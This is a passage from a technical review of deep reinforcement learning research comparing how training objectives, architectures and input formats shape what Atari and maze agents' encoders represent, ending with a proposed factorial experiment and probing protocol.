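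An agent that is competent at many goals may still fail when the game is altered. Richens and colleagues argue that coping with changes to an environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. In their example, two variables change at the same time and one causes the other, but the transition probabilities are the same whichever is the cause. An agent could know those probabilities exactly, and do well at every goal, without knowing what would happen if someone broke the link between the variables.

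## Is the training objective or the architecture responsible?

According to the theory of state abstraction, the information an encoder must keep depends on its training objective. But the agents in this debate also differed in their networks, games and training data. A few experiments come closer to isolating the cause by changing either the objective or the network and keeping the other the same.

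### DQN and PPO with the same network

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained DQN and PPO agents on overhead images of a maze that neuroscientists had used to study mice. Reaching the goal takes six two-way choices. Both networks had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 128 units and differed only in their heads. Both agents learned to solve the maze.

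The researchers examined which states each network represented similarly. A network could group states that share a best action, or states that have equivalent roles in the task even if their best actions differ. For example, in a grid of four squares with the goal at the top right, the agent should go right from the top left square and up from the bottom right square. These squares have equivalent roles because flipping the grid along the diagonal through the goal and swapping "up" with "right" turns each situation into the other.

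A mapping of this kind is called an MDP homomorphism. If g maps states to states and actions to actions, it must satisfy

P(g(s′) | g(s), g(a)) = P(s′ | s, a) and r(g(s), g(a)) = r(s, a)

for all states and actions. Bisimulation has no way to rename actions, so it keeps the two squares apart.

To measure similarity, the researchers ran each network on every state, recorded the activity in each layer and subtracted the average over all states. They then compared the resulting vectors u and v for each pair of states by their cosine similarity,

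cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. DQN's features were similar for states with equivalent roles, but not for states that merely shared a best action. PPO's showed the opposite pattern.

The two groupings are different enough for this contrast to be meaningful. Only 2.4% of all pairs of states have equivalent roles, while 30% share a best action. Of the pairs with equivalent roles, 62% also share a best action, so DQN's features will make some same-action pairs look similar as a side effect. Equivalent roles can't explain PPO's pattern, because only 5% of same-action pairs have them.

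DQN and PPO also differ in the data they use. DQN learns from a store of old experience, while PPO learns only from data its current policy has just collected. The researchers therefore trained a third algorithm, SARSA, which learns action values as DQN does but collects its data as PPO does. On a smaller maze with four choices, SARSA's features grouped states by role, like DQN's. This is good evidence that the objective matters more here than how the data is collected. However, SARSA also received an extra reward for approaching the goal, which the paper mentions only for SARSA. States with equivalent roles are equally far from the goal, so the extra reward may have encouraged the network to group them.

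Halvagal and colleagues note that in this maze, grouping states by value gives the same groups as grouping them by role. The experiment therefore can't show that DQN's features represent role rather than value. DQN may have learned features that track the expected return, as its objective requires. PPO also had a value head on the same encoder, but its value estimates were less accurate, and the policy objective seems to have shaped the encoder's features more than the value objective did.

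The main lesson for the 2019 claim is that a result for PPO may not hold for DQN, because different model-free objectives produce differently organised features. However, cosine similarity doesn't measure how well a probe could read the state. The features for two states can have a similarity of 0.95 and still differ in a small component that gives the agent's position exactly.

### Pong and transfer between Atari games

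The difference was much weaker in Pong. The researchers compared the features of ready-made DQN and PPO agents on frames and their top-to-bottom mirror images, since no one has worked out the exact groups of equivalent states. DQN's features were slightly more similar for mirrored frames than for random pairs, but PPO's were not. PPO's features were more similar for frames in which the agent chose the same action, but only in layers close to the output. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers, which look at small patches, are poorly suited to representing a symmetry of the whole screen. If so, the architecture limits which representations the value objective can produce.

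They also tested whether the difference affects transfer. Agents learned one of three games (Breakout, Pong or Space Invaders) for 10 million steps, then received new heads and trained on another. DQN's final average score was higher with the earlier training than without it in five of the six combinations, and PPO's was higher in one. One of DQN's five gains was only 0.01 points, and others were small compared with the spread between runs. In Breakout, for example, earlier training on Pong raised DQN's score from 4.15 ± 0.8 to 4.90 ± 1.4. In the sixth combination, earlier training on Space Invaders lowered DQN's Pong score by 5.89 points.

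This is weak evidence for better transfer, because each combination was run only three times. The benefit mostly disappeared when the first stage lasted 200 million steps. The researchers call the link between features and transfer a correlation, because they did not test whether changing PPO's features would improve its transfer.

### An activation function that mattered more than the losses

Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the training objective and part of the architecture together. Their DQN agents learned to reach a goal in a maze from a 15-by-15-pixel image. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained a new value network on top of it for each of 173 goal positions. They counted the features as transferring if the agent learned faster than one trained from scratch.

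The experiments varied the objective by training agents on reward alone or with one of eight auxiliary losses for tasks such as reconstructing the image, predicting the next features, or reaching extra goals. They varied the architecture by changing the activation function, which a network applies to each unit's weighted sum. Most networks use ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The alternative, FTA (fuzzy tiling activation), divides the range of possible sums into 20 bins and gives each bin its own output, so most outputs are zero for any given sum. FTA turned 32 sums into 640 features without adding weights to the encoder.

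Switching from ReLU to FTA helped transfer more than any auxiliary loss did. When trained on reward alone, ReLU features were worse than training from scratch, while FTA features transferred consistently. ReLU features were better than FTA features for goals close to the original one and much worse for distant ones. The number of features doesn't seem to explain this, because a ReLU network with 640 features followed the same pattern as the smaller one.

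One of the measurements bears directly on how much an encoder keeps beyond what the reward requires. For each pair of states, let v be the difference in value and d the distance between their features, each divided by its largest observed size. The researchers define a network's diversity as

1 − average of min( v / (d + 0.01), 1 )

which is high when states with similar values still have different features. Every FTA network had higher diversity than every ReLU network, whatever the auxiliary loss. Changing the activation function therefore changed how far the features separated states that the value function had no need to separate.

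The losses still mattered, but their effect depended on the activation function. Training on five extra goals gave the best ReLU features but made FTA features worse. Predicting the features of many future steps, known as successor features, was among the best losses with FTA and among the worst with ReLU. Training the network to output the agent's coordinates, which is close to training on state labels, was not the best choice with either activation. A researcher who tested only one activation would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which loss produces useful features.

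None of the features transferred when the new value function was linear. The features may therefore contain reusable information that a linear head or probe can't use. The PPO agents behind the 2019 claim had linear heads, but their encoders were trained together with those heads and could adapt to them.

Wang and colleagues also tested Rainbow on alternative modes built into Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout. Over 10 million frames in another mode, the agent generally did better with features learned in the default mode than when it learned from scratch. With frozen random features, it generally learned nothing in that time. Reward training had therefore produced features useful for control, although in the 2019 probes PPO features mostly gave lower scores than random ones. Rainbow and PPO are different algorithms, but the contrast is another reason not to treat a probe score as a measure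 of how useful features are.

### What networks trained to predict contain

If the objective is the main cause, networks trained to predict the game should contain more readable state. Zhang probed two such networks, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols from a learned set of 512, and a transformer predicts the next symbols. DIAMOND starts from noise and gradually turns it into the next frame. The table gives the R² of linear probes and small neural networks at the best layer in Breakout.

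| Source | Probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| IRIS | Linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| IRIS | Nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND | Linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | Nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 |

The F1 score of 0.23 for PPO's features in Breakout counts only exact values, so it can't be compared directly with the R² of 0.85. If the ball were spread evenly over 160 positions, an R² of 0.85 would mean a typical error of about 18 pixels. The F1 score also averages over roughly 31 other facts about Breakout, many of them about individual bricks.

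The nearly perfect result for the paddle proves little, because a linear probe can read the paddle's position equally well from the raw screen. The paddle is large and always in the same rows, so a network only has to preserve the information. The ball is a better test, but a linear probe might also be able to read its position from the raw screen. On an otherwise empty screen, a sum of pixels weighted by column number could give the ball's horizontal position exactly. The negative R² for raw pixels shows only that the probe didn't find such a rule from 10,000 frames.

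The untrained baseline has a similar problem. Zhang used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, with the same penalty for every network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) shows how much that choice can matter. With a fixed penalty, an untrained image model gave an R² of 0.41 for people's positions and 0.17 for animals'. Random features often vary little, so a probe needs large weights to use them, which a fixed penalty discourages. When the penalty was chosen by cross-validation, the untrained network reached 0.66 for people, compared with 0.88 for the trained one at the fixed penalty. The gap for animals, which were small, remained. Zhang's trained networks probably do encode the ball better than untrained ones, but the true difference may be smaller than Zhang's table suggests.

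It is also unclear how much prediction contributes. In IRIS, the part that compresses single frames already gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that predicts the future raised it by only 0.02. Learning to compress and reconstruct frames may have been enough to encode the ball's position.

Zhang added the probe's direction to the activity in the middle of IRIS to try to show that the networks use this information. Larger changes altered the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball. But larger changes in almost any direction might do the same, and the study reports no comparison with random directions and no check that the predicted ball moved the right way. The interventions on the Sokoban agents were much more specific.

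Even a perfect account of these world models would not explain their policies. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the networks that choose actions in IRIS and DIAMOND take images as input and have to learn their own features. Those networks are trained to earn reward inside the simulated game, much as a model-free agent is trained in the real one, so their features might omit the same things as a PPO agent's. Probing DIAMOND's policy network would provide a useful comparison, but nobody seems to have published such a probe.

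A network doesn't necessarily plan well just because probes can read the agent's position from its features. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduces LeWorldModel, a network that predicts its own features, on a task that involves moving between two rooms. Probes recovered the agent's position with a correlation above 0.99. In the original study, LeWorldModel matched or beat a rival method on the probes but planned less successfully. Its developers suspected that the dynamics model or the planning procedure caused the weaker planning, rather than the features.

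### Giving the agent the objects

Another approach changes only the input and keeps the objective and nearly all of the network. Davidson and Lake (2020) did this in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using Rainbow agents in Frostbite, a game where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo while avoiding animals. For each frame, a program used colours and screen positions to make eight masks showing where each type of object was. Some agents received the masks along with the usual frames, some received only the masks, and some received a single mask covering all the moving objects.

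| Input | Score after one day of play | Score after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Frames only | 2,443 ± 661 | 9,748 ± 1,652 |
| Frames and eight masks | 2,352 ± 617 | 14,277 ± 1,282 |
| Eight masks only | 2,428 ± 612 | 14,698 ± 2,038 |
| Frames and one shared mask | 4,426 ± 585 | 13,169 ± 1,209 |

Training time is measured in days of human play at normal speed, and each score is an average over ten training runs, shown with its standard error. The eight masks raised the final score by almost half, but they did not speed up learning on the first day. A frames-only agent with extra filters to match the number of weights did no better than the ordinary frames-only agent. The single mask gave about three quarters of the final gain, so much of the benefit may come from separating moving things from the background rather than from identifying them.

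Davidson and Lake then blanked out one mask at a time in the trained agents. Scores fell sharply without the mask for the player, the land, the ice floes or the igloo, even for agents that still received frames showing those objects. So the reward objective led the network to use object information when it was easy to access. They also surrounded the player with aliens from Space Invaders. Agents with masks predicted high returns when the masks labelled the aliens as edible fish and low returns when they labelled them as dangerous crabs. These agents had learned a response to each category that they could apply to a new shape.

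The program made the masks from full-size colour frames, while Rainbow receives small greyscale frames, so the masks may have included details missing from Rainbow's input. If so, some of the gain comes from extra information rather than an easier format. The result also comes from only one game. In the Schema Network experiments, A3C still failed on altered games even when it received object labels.

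The masked frames that protected PPO agents from the shortcut in Pong come from OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking), which Blüml and colleagues also tested on other games. Masking often made little difference in the unaltered games, but in Ms. Pac-Man it raised the score from 3,174 to 5,880, even though it also removed the maze walls. A version that put each type of object in its own image layer scored 7,188.

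Masking can make agents less able to handle changes to a game, as in River Raid, where the player flies a plane along a river. Masked agents, which couldn't see the banks, scored about as well as agents with full frames (7,939 and 7,849). When the researchers straightened the river, the masked agents' score fell to 2,904, while agents with full frames still scored 6,689. The masked agents had apparently learned the river's course by playing the same one repeatedly, so they didn't need to perceive the river to score well in the original game.

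These studies measured scores, value predictions and responses to missing masks, but didn't probe the features. They suggest that extracting objects from pixels is part of the difficulty for model-free agents. They don't show whether a different encoder would extract objects if it were trained on the same reward and frames.

### Changing the encoder

Recent work on encoders for pixel-based agents has focused on the connection between the convolutional and fully connected layers. A standard encoder flattens its last feature maps into one long list of numbers, and each unit in the next layer has a separate weight for every number. According to *Impoola* (2025), that layer holds 72.75% of the 1.44 million weights in a widened version of the encoder used by IMPALA. *Impoola* replaces the flattening with global average pooling, which reduces each map to its mean. This cuts the network to about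 409,000 weights, with 4.06% of them in that layer, and improves performance.

*Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that several complex methods for training large agents work because they relieve this bottleneck, and that the simpler average pooling can do as well or better. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) argues against averaging, which it expects to blur the most important features. Its encoder instead keeps the strongest activation in each small region and then flattens the result.

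Such changes can improve an agent's score without making objects easier for a probe to decode. Average pooling keeps only the mean of each feature map, which doesn't show where on the map the activity was unless earlier layers have already converted position into differences between maps. An agent with average pooling might therefore play better even though a probe recovers positions less well from its last layer. None of the three papers appears to have tested this.

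*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) comes closer to the missing measurement. It compares densely and sparsely connected recurrent PPO agents, using linear regression to predict each agent's past and future positions from its units' activity. The positions were easier to predict from the sparse networks, which also divided more clearly into units that carried information about the past and units that carried information about the future. Because the algorithm was the same, the difference in how readable the state was came from the connections alone.

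Architecture can also supply useful features before any training, as Norton's agents with random encoders showed in Pong. In Breakout, however, the average training score of such agents was 200 to 232 points below that of agents that trained their encoders, even with the average screen subtracted. Random convolutional features are apparently good enough for Pong but not for Breakout, so the contribution of training depends on the task even when the network stays the same.

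### When a change to one alters the other

Garcin and colleagues found that architecture can also affect features indirectly. In their Procgen agents, a separate policy encoder carried 37% more information about returns than a shared encoder did, even though the separate one was not trained on a value loss. The difference seems to come from the data, because the value function's predictions influence which actions PPO reinforces, and so which parts of the game the agent visits.

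To check this, the researchers divided the information in the features by the information available in the observations,

C = min( I(Z; V) / I(O; V), 1 )

where I is mutual information, Z the features, V the return and O the observation. C did not change significantly when they separated the encoders. The policy's encoder had not become better at extracting information about returns, but the agent was now seeing frames that contained more of it. A probe trained on each agent's own frames could easily mistake this for a difference between encoders.

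Data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, improved scores for every algorithm the researchers tested but barely changed any of their four information measures. Training the policy's encoder to predict the game's dynamics helped two of the algorithms but not PPO. The researchers attribute PPO's lack of benefit to its smaller and less varied batches of data.

On balance, the objective better explains the low scores in the 2019 table, since other kinds of training made far more state readable from the same base encoder. The poor results with ResNet-18 on the natural-image tasks also suggest that a more powerful network isn't enough. But training on reward alone isn't sufficient to cause the failure, since it produced usable features for cheese in a maze and boxes in Sokoban. Those agents trained on many layouts, and some had memory that preserved the board's spatial structure.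 Wang and colleagues also found that one small change to a network can have a larger effect than any auxiliary loss in their study.

The objective probably determines which information the network must keep, while the architecture and the data determine how much other information it keeps and in what form. That would explain why changing the activation function can reverse the effect of a loss. This is still a hypothesis, because no published experiment seems to have varied all three and probed the features.

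### An experiment that could separate the causes

A decisive experiment would train agents with every combination of objective, architecture and task variety. One possible version has the following settings.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Objective | PPO; DQN; PPO with an added loss for predicting the next features; prediction alone, followed by training the heads on reward; a random encoder with trained heads |
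| Architecture | A standard convolutional encoder; the same with average pooling; a deep residual network; a convolutional network with memory |
| Task variety | One fixed game; the same game with varied colours, starting positions and opponents |

This gives 40 combinations, and training each one five times would produce 200 agents. Blüml and colleagues needed two to four hours on one GPU to train a PPO agent for 40 million frames. At that rate, training all 200 agents on one game would take 400 to 800 GPU-hours. The larger networks would need more, but the total would still be modest by current standards.

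Researchers would then probe every layer of every agent on the same set of frames, so that differences in the states the agents visited couldn't affect the scores. In Pong, those frames should include some from the game with the still opponent. Researchers should use both linear and nonlinear probes and choose the penalty separately for each network. They should also report the error for each object in pixels, because an average over the whole scene can hide a failure on a small object. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) found this in a robot task, where a large, easily recognised arm dominated the measure of how well an encoder had separated the objects, and the small cube that the robot had to move contributed little.

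Suppose S is the probe score for the ball, and A and B are two architectures. The interaction between objective and architecture is

[S(prediction, A) − S(reward, A)] − [S(prediction, B) − S(reward, B)]

The interaction between training objective and architecture is the difference between how much networks A and B improve when prediction replaces reward. If it is close to zero, both networks improve by about the same amount. If prediction raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9 in A but only from 0.8 to 0.9 in B, the interaction is 0.5, and reward training would be a serious problem only for networks like A. The same calculation for task variety would show whether varied layouts make up for the lack of a prediction loss.

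Comparing agents at equal training time could still mislead, since an agent that plays poorly may have poor features only because it has learned little. Researchers should also compare agents at equal scores, using versions saved during training. To test whether the policy uses information about the ball, they would then patch activations in each layer where a probe locates the ball, with changes of the same size in random directions as a control. Finally, they would test the agents on the altered games without retraining.
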